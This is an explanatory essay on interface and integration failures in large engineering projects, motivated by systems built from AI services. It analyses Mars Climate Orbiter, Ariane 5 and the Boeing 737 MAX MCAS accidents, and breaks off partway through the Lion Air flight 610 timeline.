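# Interface and integration failures in large engineering projects, and what they imply for systems built from AI services

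## What an interface is, and how one fails

Interface and integration failures arise where separately built parts of a system meet. An airliner, a spacecraft or an operating system is too much work for one team, so different teams or companies build the parts. Somebody then has to join the parts, test them together and make the whole system run, which engineers call integration. An interface is the place where two parts meet.

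The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a definition from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, under which an interface exists wherever two or more system elements meet and act on or communicate with each other. Vipavetz, Price and colleagues (2016), in *Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering*, add that each interface has a source, a destination and some means of interaction. These definitions help an engineer find an interface, but they don't specify what has to be agreed there. In *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (1971), the computer scientist David Parnas warned that people think of a connection between two parts as the data and commands that pass across it, and that this view is dangerously incomplete. For Parnas, the connection consists of all the assumptions about each part that are built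 into the design of the other. An interface is therefore the boundary where two parts meet, together with everything about each part that the other's design must account for if the two are to work together.

### Two programs and a file

Suppose one program records the level of a river and writes it to a file every hour. A second program, which another team wrote for a flood-warning office, reads the file and raises an alarm when the level passes a threshold. All that passes between them is a short table of times and numbers. The two teams still have to agree on quite a lot:

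- Format. Both programs need the same order of columns, the same separator and the same way of writing a date. If one team writes 3 April as 03/04 and the other puts the month first, the reading ends up under 4 March.
- Units and meaning. A level of 6 could be in feet or in metres. It could also be a height above the river bed or above sea level, and a column heading that says "metres" does nothing to settle that.
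- Range of values. If the second program has room only for levels up to 9.99, it may work for years and then fail in the largest flood.
- Timing. If the first program finishes writing at two minutes past the hour and the second opens the file on the hour, the second gets an old reading, or half a file.
- Behaviour after a fault. When the gauge breaks, the first program might write a zero, repeat the last good value or write nothing. The second program will treat a zero as a very low river.
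- Responsibility. Somebody has to reject impossible readings, and each team may think the other is doing it. Somebody also has to give warning before changing the file.

NASA's *Interface Design Description*, which draws on an older US Defense Department template, covers the same points and more. For each item of data, it calls for the type, size and format, units, range of values, accuracy and precision, timing and sequence, any security constraints, and the sender and receiver. It also calls for error-handling routines and responsible parties. Documenting every value at every boundary of a spacecraft this way takes a lot of work.

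The mismatch in units is the clearest example of how a failure gets through testing. The first team writes the file in feet and checks it against a gauge marked in feet, and the test passes. The second team believes the file is in metres and tests its program on a made-up file in metres, and that test passes too. Neither team's tests could have caught the problem, because each team based its test on the same belief about units as its program. The problem first appears when the second program reads the real file and the office raises an alarm for a river at 12 feet (under 4 metres), although the threshold is 5 metres.

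In that case a written agreement would have helped, if both teams had read it. Sometimes no agreement exists because nobody ever made the decision. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, described an example in a comment on a 2016 summary of Parnas's paper. Hadoop's file store happened to let several threads of one program write to the same output safely at the same time, although the general Java specification did not require this. HBase, a database that runs on top of Hadoop, came to depend on that behaviour, and it broke when the Hadoop developers shipped encrypted storage that lacked it. They decided that the accidental behaviour was now part of the interface, documented it and patched the new code. The developer added that the team does not know everything other programs rely on, and finds out when people complain.

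This is one anecdote, though it comes from somebody close to the code. It shows why a rule that Parnas drew from his definition is hard to follow. Under the rule, a team may freely change its part only if the change doesn't break the other parts' assumptions about it. The team therefore needs a complete list of those assumptions, and the Hadoop developers did not have one.

### Why projects divide the work

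Giving the whole job to a small group of very good people would reduce the number of boundaries, but a large system could take them too long to build. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, was sympathetic to the idea but showed the problem with a calculation in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He wrote that OS/360 probably took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at the peak. He then imagined a team of ten who were seven times as productive as ordinary programmers because of their talent, and allowed another factor of seven because so small a team spends less time communicating. Even with these factors, which he meant as generous upper bounds, the job would take 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete.

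Dividing a system into parts has benefits besides speed. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) listed three benefits that people expected: separate groups can work with little communication, a team can drastically change one part without changing the others, and a person can study the system one part at a time. The last two would matter even to a single builder with unlimited time.

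NASA's *Interface Management*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, notes that contractor arrangements and organisational decisions will also dictate where some interfaces fall. Two companies may share a boundary because of how the contracts were awarded, whether or not it is a convenient place to divide the machine.

### How the number of interfaces grows

The number of possible interfaces rises much faster than the number of parts. Each of n parts could connect to n − 1 others, and each connection involves two parts, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Three parts give 3 pairs, ten give 45, and a hundred give 4,950, which is 110 times as many as ten give. Brooks used the same formula for the effort of coordinating the parts of a task, and added that the effort is greater still if people have to settle things three or four at a time. Ten parts contain 120 possible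 groups of three, and a hundred parts contain 161,700.

These figures are maximums, and a competent designer stays far below them. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) held in the *IBM Systems Journal* that a programmer can more easily understand a module on its own when it has few, simple links to other modules. Design guidelines from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, likewise begin with minimising the number of interfaces and simplifying all of them. If each of 100 parts connects to only four others, the system has 200 interfaces, about 4 per cent of the possible total, and the number then grows in proportion to the number of parts. Even so, with the six headings from the river example, 200 interfaces leave 1,200 points that people must agree on.

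Counting connections also doesn't show how much passes through each one. Parnas showed this with a small program that builds an index from lines of text. It rotates the words of each line so that every word comes first once, then puts all the results in alphabetical order. He divided the program into modules in two ways. In the first, each processing step was a module, and all the modules worked directly on the stored lines, so changing how the lines were stored would mean changing every module. In the second, one module held the lines and the others got characters from it by position, so the same change would affect only that module. The running program could be identical in both cases. Parnas called the second approach information hiding, meaning that each module keeps one design decision from all the others. Decades later, in a comment on the 2016 summary, he confirmed that he still thought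 teams should share documentation of their interfaces but not their code. His reason was that good programmers use whatever they know, so one who knows that a list happens to be sorted will rely on its order.

Two parts that a designer leaves unconnected on the diagram can still affect each other physically. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, another chapter of the systems engineering handbook, lists mechanical, fluid, thermal, electrical, data, logical and human interfaces, and warns that interactions through them can be subtle and have unintended consequences. For example, two electronic boxes that exchange no data may still share a power supply or heat each other up.

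### From requirements down to parts and back up

Engineers usually draw the order of development as a letter V. The US Federal Highway Administration describes a project as starting at the top left with what the people concerned need, turning those needs into requirements, designing and building at the bottom, then climbing the right side through testing to a final check that the system is useful to those people. *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, which deals with intelligent transport systems, gives finer steps. The left side runs down through the concept of operations, the system requirements, the high-level design and the detailed design. After the building work at the bottom, the right side runs up through tests of single units or devices, then checks of subsystems and of the whole system. A project therefore settles the interfaces between its largest pieces fairly early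 but cannot test them with the real pieces until fairly late.

Verification means checking that a part, or the whole system, meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification fits the real use. NASA describes the difference as whether "the product was built right" and whether "the right product was built". *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits a similar pair of questions to Barry Boehm in 1984. The flood-warning system could pass verification and still fail validation if the specification requires hourly readings and the river can overflow its banks in twenty minutes.

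A unit test is verification at the smallest scale. NASA's *SWE-062*, a software engineering requirement with guidance attached, describes it as running a range of inputs through one unit, including maximum, minimum, invalid, empty and corrupt values, to check that it produces only the intended outputs. To test a unit alone, developers have to replace its neighbours with stand-ins, such as the stubs, drivers and simulations mentioned in NASA's *SWE-066*, on testing in general. An integration test puts real components together and checks that they interact correctly, with attention to data flow, performance and error handling across interfaces. SEBoK's *System Verification*, from a reference guide to systems engineering, is more demanding and calls for checking every interface and interaction between the elements of an assembled group.

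The distinction matters because a developer writes a stand-in, or stub, from their own understanding of the neighbouring part, and so builds any misunderstanding into it. The metric test file had the same problem. More unit tests of the same kind will not expose the misunderstanding, however thoroughly they cover extreme values.

End-to-end tests are at a higher level and run a complete operation through the whole system. According to NASA's *Product Verification*, they should demonstrate that interfaces are compatible and that the whole system does what people want, if possible on the actual flight hardware before launch. By design, they concentrate on the external interfaces of each major item, so calls between routines inside one item go untested unless earlier tests cover them.

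All of this takes time, and it comes at the end of a project. Brooks recommended giving a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code, a quarter to component tests and early system tests, and the last quarter to testing the whole system once every component is available. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most did, and many were on schedule until system testing began.

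### Can correct parts make a faulty whole?

The claim is that correctly built parts can fail when joined. This is testable only if "correctly built" means that each part meets its own specification. The river example shows that such failures can happen, but it cannot show how often they happen in real projects, how much of the damage they cause compared with defects inside parts, or what prevents them.

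Real cases do not always fit the claim as well as their reputation suggests, but a little-known one from the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft does. According to NASA, engineers had problems with the spacecraft's main wiring harness during integration and testing. The builders had followed their documentation, but the harness did not match the spacecraft because nobody had updated the documentation after design changes. This happened in part because the government and the contractor had each prepared their own interface drawings.

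Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 after a confusion between English and metric units, is much better known but fits less well, because one part did not meet its specification. According to NASA's account, the interface documentation required metric units, but a ground software file contained English ones. NASA argues in its testing guidance that testing the software against its requirements would have revealed the inconsistency. If so, ordinary verification of that one part could have caught the error before integration. There was still a failure at the interface, since the people on one side of it did not follow the documentation.

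Reuse makes the word "correct" even more ambiguous. A part may meet every requirement of the system it was built for and still be wrong for the next one. NASA tells engineers not to rely on a reused product's record in its original application. Whether such a part is correct depends on the specification it is judged against, and people who describe accidents rarely say which one they mean.

The question has become relevant to artificial intelligence because of a proposal by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each performing tasks for people or for other services, rather than the single agent with its own goals that earlier discussions had described. Such a system would have an interface wherever one service hands work to another.

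The evidence on how such joins turn out varies in kind and quality. Accident reports reconstruct single failures in great detail, but investigators write them only when something has gone wrong, so they cannot give a failure rate. Programme audits add projects that ran late or over budget but caused no deaths. Defect counts come closer to giving a rate, provided the people counting agree on what an interface fault is. The practices engineers use to control interfaces and contain faults, and the formal theory of what one component may assume about another, bear on what can be prevented. Case studies of systems whose members are managed independently cover the situation where no one is in charge of the whole. For AI, there are surveys and field studies of learned components used outside the conditions they were tested in. There are also experiments in which several AI agents share a task, and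 these come closest to the arrangement Drexler described.

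## Accident reports: Mars Climate Orbiter and Ariane 5

Engineers who write about interfaces often return to two losses, Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 and the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. An official board investigated each one within weeks and published enough technical detail to trace a single value from one part to the next. In both cases, one computer program misread what another had sent. For the orbiter, a program violated a correct specification, whereas the supplier of the Ariane unit followed a specification that was incomplete.

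### Mars Climate Orbiter: from the thrusters to the navigators

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander, which was due to arrive ten weeks after it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and did the navigation. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built the spacecraft and operated it from day to day. So the navigators worked for a different organisation from the people who knew what the thrusters were doing.

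The navigators needed to know about the thrusters because each firing nudged the spacecraft slightly off its path. The orbiter kept itself pointing the right way with reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the body. When a wheel speeds up, the spacecraft turns the other way. Sunlight pressed unevenly on the solar panel and tended to turn the spacecraft, so the wheels had to spin faster and faster to hold it steady. Before they reached their limit, the spacecraft fired its thrusters and slowed the wheels down, a procedure NASA calls angular momentum desaturation (AMD).

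NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the thruster data from the spacecraft to JPL's navigators. After a firing, the spacecraft sent data to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) using a model of the thrusters based on the manufacturer's figures. The program wrote its results to the AMD file, which the navigators used to calculate the trajectory. A software interface specification set out the file's format and required the impulse in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-seconds.

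A hypothetical thruster firing with an impulse of 1 pound-second shows the size of the error. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the file should have contained 4.45. It would instead have contained 1, which the navigation software would have treated as 1 newton-second, or 22 per cent of the real impulse. The spacecraft had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so the firing would change its velocity by about 7 millimetres per second, while the navigators' model would allow for 1.6. Unless somebody corrected the model from tracking data, the difference of 5.5 millimetres per second would put the spacecraft almost half a kilometre from its modelled position after a day of coasting, and about 14 kilometres from it after a month.

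The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation correctly, in metric units. It routinely sent Earth its figures for the velocity changes, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

### Nine months without finding it

For the first four months the navigators couldn't use the AMD files, because the files had format errors and wrong specifications for the spacecraft's orientation. These errors weren't fixed until April 1999. In the meantime Lockheed Martin e-mailed the navigators whenever a desaturation took place, and the navigators estimated its effect from the timing. Once they had the repaired files, it was clear within a week that the figures understated the effect of the firings. This was about five months before the loss.

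The navigators could not measure the full push directly. They relied on the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which shows how fast a spacecraft is moving towards or away from the Earth. Most of the thrust in a desaturation was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and the Earth, so little of it showed up in the tracking data. Most of the thrust was also at right angles to the direction of flight, so the spacecraft passed closer to Mars than they had estimated.

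The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. They had been working on Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with symmetrical solar panels, and assumed the new spacecraft was similar. But its single panel was lopsided, so sunlight turned the spacecraft more strongly. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, then decided the flip was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. If anything, the extra firings gave people more chances to notice the error.

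 But they multiplied it, and they gave the navigators one more thing to explain about a spacecraft they did not know well.

JPL had a formal procedure for reporting and following up an "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly", but the navigators relied on e-mail instead. The board concluded that they did not get their concerns across to the spacecraft team or the project's managers, and that the spacecraft team did not understand the concerns. The navigation group was also small, with its leader and one navigator handling Mars Climate Orbiter while the operations project ran three missions at once. The group had joined shortly before launch and had taken no part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software.

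On 15 September 1999 the spacecraft made its last planned course correction. The figures for its first closest approach to Mars then changed as follows:

| Stage | Altitude above Mars |
|---|---|
| Plan for the correction of 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

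Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive at altitudes as low as 80 km. Every estimate before the burn was above that, but the estimates had fallen by half in eight days. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had finished the analysis, tests or procedures for one, and the sequence already running on board left no time for it. A change of orbit could also have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for the lander. The burn went ahead on 23 September. The signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never came back.

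Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days after that. People search harder after a spacecraft is lost, so a conversation in May might not have revealed the error as quickly. Still, the two organisations together seem to have had what they needed to find it.

### A faulty program and a project that missed it

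Mars Climate Orbiter is a poor example of correct parts making a faulty whole, because one part was wrong. The interface specification required the right unit and the navigation software expected it, but the SM_FORCES program wrote its output file in a different one. According to NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a training case study, neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly. Checking the file against a hand calculation for one thruster firing would have exposed the error.

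An end-to-end test should have found the error too. Engineers could have run a known thruster firing through the whole system and checked the velocity change it calculated. The board wrote that such testing "did not appear to be accomplished". Some testing did take place, but the board noted in its second report (NASA, 2000) that checks on the module, and later on the navigation algorithms, had missed the error despite evidence of an anomaly. The program would have been reviewed more closely if anyone had classified it as critical to the mission. The board also considered the development team's inexperience a key factor.

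The board named a single root cause, the failure to use metric units in the code. NASA officials had described the loss differently six weeks earlier. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said the problem was "the failure of NASA's systems engineering" and of the checks that should have detected the error, rather than the error itself. Carl Pilcher, another NASA official, made the same point in the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* and said the loss was not a failure of Lockheed Martin.

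Much of the difference comes from how NASA's draft rules for investigations defined a root cause, as the first action or omission in the chain of events that policy, procedure or individual adherence to them could have controlled. The programmers' mistake came before any failure to catch it, so it counts as the root cause however many people missed it afterwards. The board listed the inadequate verification as one of eight contributing causes, and remarked that mistakes happen on spacecraft projects but that there are usually enough checks to catch them.

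Weiler made his statement the day after the unit error was discovered, before the mishap board existed, so it was a judgement rather than a finding. Later investigations largely supported it. The mishap board's second report cited strong evidence of inadequate systems engineering. The project had no mission systems engineer during the flight to connect the spacecraft, instrument and ground system teams, and it had either not completed its interface control process or not done it rigorously enough. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) also found that the checks had failed, and gave underfunding as a reason. It estimated that the project, which had to deliver both the orbiter and the lander, was underfunded by at least 30 per cent.

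The trajectory was wrong because of the faulty program, and nobody corrected it because the systems engineering was weak. Someone classifying accidents by cause could reasonably put this one under either, which makes interface failures hard to count.

### Ariane 5: a unit that followed its specification

Ariane 5 was a new European launcher, but the design of its inertial reference system, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. This unit contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. It sent angles and velocities to the main on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it, so that the main computer could switch over if the active one failed.

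That software included a function that aligned the unit before launch. It worked out which way was down and which way was north, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart quickly if they stopped the countdown in the last few seconds. A normal alignment would have taken 45 minutes or more, which could have made them miss a short launch window. They used this feature once, in 1989.

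Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the project kept it for commonality, presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The function calculated an internal value called BH, for horizontal bias, which was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Converting a value outside that range, such as 40,000, produces an error unless the programmer has added code to handle it.

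Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected to keep the computer within its maximum workload target of 80 per cent, reasoning that these variables either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. BH did stay within the limit on Ariane 4 flights, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The source code also gave no justification for leaving them unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble spotting the assumption.

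On 4 June 1996 the first flight went normally until 36.7 seconds after the start of the main engine ignition sequence, or about 30 seconds after lift-off. Then things happened very fast:

1. In the backup unit, BH exceeded the 16-bit limit and the conversion produced an error.
2. The specification had one rule for errors of every kind: signal the failure, store the details in memory and shut down the processor. The backup unit shut down.
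3. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason, and the main computer had nothing to switch to.
4. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel through the air. At about 39 seconds it began to break up, and this triggered its self-destruct system.

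The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the error.

The board said the overflow did not have to be fatal. The alignment result was useless by that stage, and the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, since when one unit fails the other is probably still healthy, but an identical backup contains the same design errors. Nancy Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, observed that both computers shut themselves down "exactly as they were designed to do".

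Step 4 is a second interface failure, and it gets less attention. One computer sent a message that its designers meant to signal a failure, and the other computer processed it as an angle. This is the same kind of problem as the broken river gauge that writes a zero. The board's published report records the step but does not explain why the flight program accepted the message as data.

Ariane 5 fits the idea of correct parts and a faulty whole in the sense that the unit met its specification. The board wrote that the supplier was only following that specification when it made the processor stop after an error. The board attached even more importance to the partners' joint agreement not to include the Ariane 5 trajectory in the unit's requirements and specification. The unit therefore passed verification against its specification even though it could not cope with the flight, and it would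 have failed validation.

Leveson wrote that in most of the accidents she studied, the components operated according to their specifications and their combined behaviour was disastrous. Ariane 5 is a reasonable but imperfect example of this, while Mars Climate Orbiter, also in her sample, doesn't fit the description. The Ariane board's formal conclusion blamed "specification and design errors" in the inertial reference system's software, and an unprotected conversion can be called a design error whether or not a requirement forbids it. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputes the emphasis on software engineering and treats the loss as a problem of system engineering. Computer scientists have also argued over whether a formal contract on the reused code would have prevented the loss.

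### Why the real units stayed out of the simulations

The supplier tested the unit rigorously under environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by rotating the unit on a turntable and feeding it artificial accelerometer signals. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure, and that it wasn't done mainly because the specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory.

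The project also ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the on-board computer's commands steered a simulated rocket, and the rocket's simulated movement determined the next sensor readings sent to the computer. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two inertial units. The real units were used in some open-loop tests, but as far as the board could tell, those tests checked only electrical connections and basic communication.

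The original plan had been to include the real units and replace the signals from their sensors with simulated ones. In 1992 the project changed its mind, for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from the equipment tests.
- The navigation software needed very precise measurements, and the electronics that created the test signals could not match that precision.
- Engineers wanted to simulate failures of the units, which they could do with a model but not with real equipment.
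- The real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, so connecting them would make the electronics more complicated and perhaps less precise.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had drawn the wrong conclusion. A system test should also show that the whole system works in its particular application, and for that purpose a less accurate simulation with the real units would have been better. Engineers could have demonstrated the precision of the guidance separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

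The argument from equipment qualification looks especially weak in hindsight. The equipment tests left out the trajectory because the specification did, and the system tests left out the real units because the equipment tests had supposedly covered them. The people at each level relied on the other level to test the real units on the trajectory. The software models were no substitute because, as ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) acknowledged, the simulations left out the alignment function.

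After the Ariane 5 accident, engineers ran the inertial reference unit's software with the actual flight trajectory, and it failed in the same way. They had also recovered both units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site and read the stored error details from memory. This is unusually good evidence for an accident investigation. For Mars Climate Orbiter, the error in measurement units is not in doubt, but there was no wreckage, and the board could only say that the spacecraft had either broken up in the atmosphere or passed through it and gone back into orbit around the Sun.

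### What better specifications or tests would have changed

Mars Climate Orbiter had a correct interface specification that people did not use, so a better one would not have helped. In the case of Ariane 5, the supplier's specification omitted the new trajectory, and more diligent testing against it would not have helped. It also omitted the limits of the chosen software, which the launcher's engineers needed to know. The Ariane board wanted warnings about such limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. ESA promised a better flow of information both ways, with equipment specialists describing how a unit behaves normally and when it fails, and system engineers describing how they will use it in flight.

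The board also asked the project to identify every implicit assumption the flight software made about the values it would receive, and to check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment. The result would be close to the list of assumptions that Parnas's rule requires. The Ariane engineers had considered BH and agreed on an assumption about it, but that assumption became hard to find in the project's documents.

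Testing the real parts with realistic inputs would probably have caught both errors, and no other measure in the two reports is as likely to have done so. SM_FORCES and the navigation software both ran on the ground, so there was no physical obstacle to testing them together. Ariane 5 was harder to test because engineers could not reproduce the rocket's acceleration on a test bench and would have had to accept a less accurate simulation. NASA's *Deficiencies in Mission Critical Software Development for Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)* (2000) gave much narrower advice, telling projects to verify consistent units on all parameters, which is sensible but would not have helped Ariane 5.

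Both boards worked quickly, which limited what they could establish about earlier causes. NASA's board concentrated at first on lessons that could still help Mars Polar Lander. It compiled its list of causes by alternating between individual brainstorming and group discussion, so the list is expert judgement and doesn't show how much each contributing cause mattered. Leveson complained that several of the boards whose reports she read had blamed software without investigating in depth how it was developed. The published Ariane report has a similar gap at a crucial point, since it shows that the partners agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification but doesn't explain why.

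## Accident reports: the Boeing 737 MAX and its MCAS software

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a sensor sent wrong values, and a flight control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Unlike the Ariane 5 units, which shut down after an error, the MAX sensor kept sending values with no indication that they were wrong.

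### What MCAS was for

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air, which is different from how far the nose points up. If the nose is 5 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft is sinking along a path 5 degrees below it, the angle of attack is about 10 degrees. When this angle gets too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall. Under US rules, the control column must not become easier to pull back as the aircraft approaches a stall.

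The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests and analysis suggested that the engines would worsen the feel of the control column at high angles of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on the first crash, also gives a commercial reason for MCAS. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

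MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Raising its front edge lifts the tail and lowers the nose. Pilots normally trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser with electric switches until they no longer have to push or pull on the column. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it started when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The trim switches stopped it, but it could start again five seconds later if the measured angle was still high. On other 737s, pulling back on the column also stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

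The aircraft had two flight control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, which are vanes that line up with the airflow. During each flight, only one computer ran MCAS, and it used only the vane on its own side. MCAS was an extension of the older Speed Trim System, which also ran on one computer at a time.

### The change during flight testing

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, while the limit at high speed stayed close to the original. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations without a correction could move it to its limit.

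Boeing reconsidered the hazard after this change but kept the old rating, because its engineers thought a fault at high speed was the worse case, and little had changed there. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how Boeing checked the low-speed case. In one place it records that pilots tried the full movement in a simulator and rated it minor, and in another that nobody simulated the 2.5 degrees.

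Several safety and certification documents omitted MCAS's expansion to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the system safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the expansion either.

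Boeing had briefed the FAA's flight test staff on the change and documented it in a separate system description. But KNKT thought the FAA's flight control specialists might not have known about it, because the stabiliser's safety assessment was out of date.

### The assumptions and the hazard class

If an interface includes everything that one part's design assumes about another, as Parnas held, then MCAS had one interface with the vane and another with the pilots. Boeing's analysis relied on three assumptions about them:

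- The sensor value was sound. The aircraft's computers monitored the electrical circuits inside each sensor and rejected its data if they found a fault. But a sensor with healthy circuits could still give a wrong angle.
- Pilots would re-trim promptly. Boeing allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it only about 1.1 degrees.
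- Repeated activation was no worse than one. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, and reasoned that pilots would return the aircraft to trim after each.

The third assumption depends on the second, and it was fragile because the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. With the flaps up, the switches moved it at only 0.2 degrees per second, so a pilot would have to hold the switch for almost 11 seconds to undo 8 seconds of MCAS. A pilot who held it for less would start the next MCAS activation with the nose already too low.

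The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found no studies to support the four-second figure. It traced the three-second reaction time to guidance the FAA wrote in 1968 for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to react, even to events they were expecting.

These assumptions supported classifying unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "Major" hazard, meaning it could significantly reduce the safety margin or increase the crew's workload. A Major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The next class up, "Hazardous", covers failures after which the crew might not perform their tasks accurately or completely, and these may occur up to once in 10 million hours.

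KNKT roughly estimated one sensor failure per million hours, based on a single failure in the small MAX fleet. That rate would be acceptable for a Major failure but ten times too high for a Hazardous one. Boeing's longer record for all 737s, with 25 false stall warnings in 240 million hours, suggests a lower rate, close to the Hazardous limit. Because the rating was Major, Boeing also did not have to list each way a part could fail and trace the effects. KNKT thought that doing so could have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

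Boeing rated the failure as Hazardous in less common flight conditions. To meet the stricter limit for that rating, it multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. The joint reviewers said this was not standard industry practice.

### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the Indonesian crash, an engineer fitted a replacement left sensor that read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, a third pilot in the cockpit warned the crew that the aircraft was diving, and they cut the power to the stabiliser motor after MCAS had activated 12 times. The crew landed safely, but the captain's written report left out the false stall warning and the use of the cutout switches, so the maintenance engineer looked for a fault in the air-pressure system.

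The next morning's crew had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual and the training on differences from the older 737, and the FAA had agreed. KNKT reconstructed the flight from the recorders (times are local):

- 06:20. The two sensors already disagree by 21 degrees during the take-off run, but no display shows it. As the nose lifts, the captain's column starts shaking to warn of a stall. A warning that the two airspeed readings disagree follows.
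- 06:21. The altitude readings disagree as well. The first officer reports a "flight control problem" to the air traffic controller.
- 06:22. The crew retract the flaps and MCAS starts. The captain pulls on the column within two seconds but does not use the trim switches for about ten. The aircraft loses some 600 feet. The crew put the flaps out again, which keeps MCAS off, though they don't know that.
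- 06:23 to 06:24. The aircraft climbs towards 5,000 feet while the first officer looks for the checklist for unreliable airspeed.
- 06:25. The flaps come up again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS restarts.
- 06:26 to 06:30. MCAS activates repeatedly, and the captain trims the nose back up each time. The first officer reads the checklist and answers the controller, who keeps giving them new headings. By the time the captain hands over control, there have been 21 activations since the flaps came up for the second time.

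The first officer was flying during the last minute. Trim is measured in degrees, and a lower number means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down.

| Time | Event | Trim afterwards | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS runs for 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:19 | First officer trims up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
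| 06:31:27 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:36 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS runs for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

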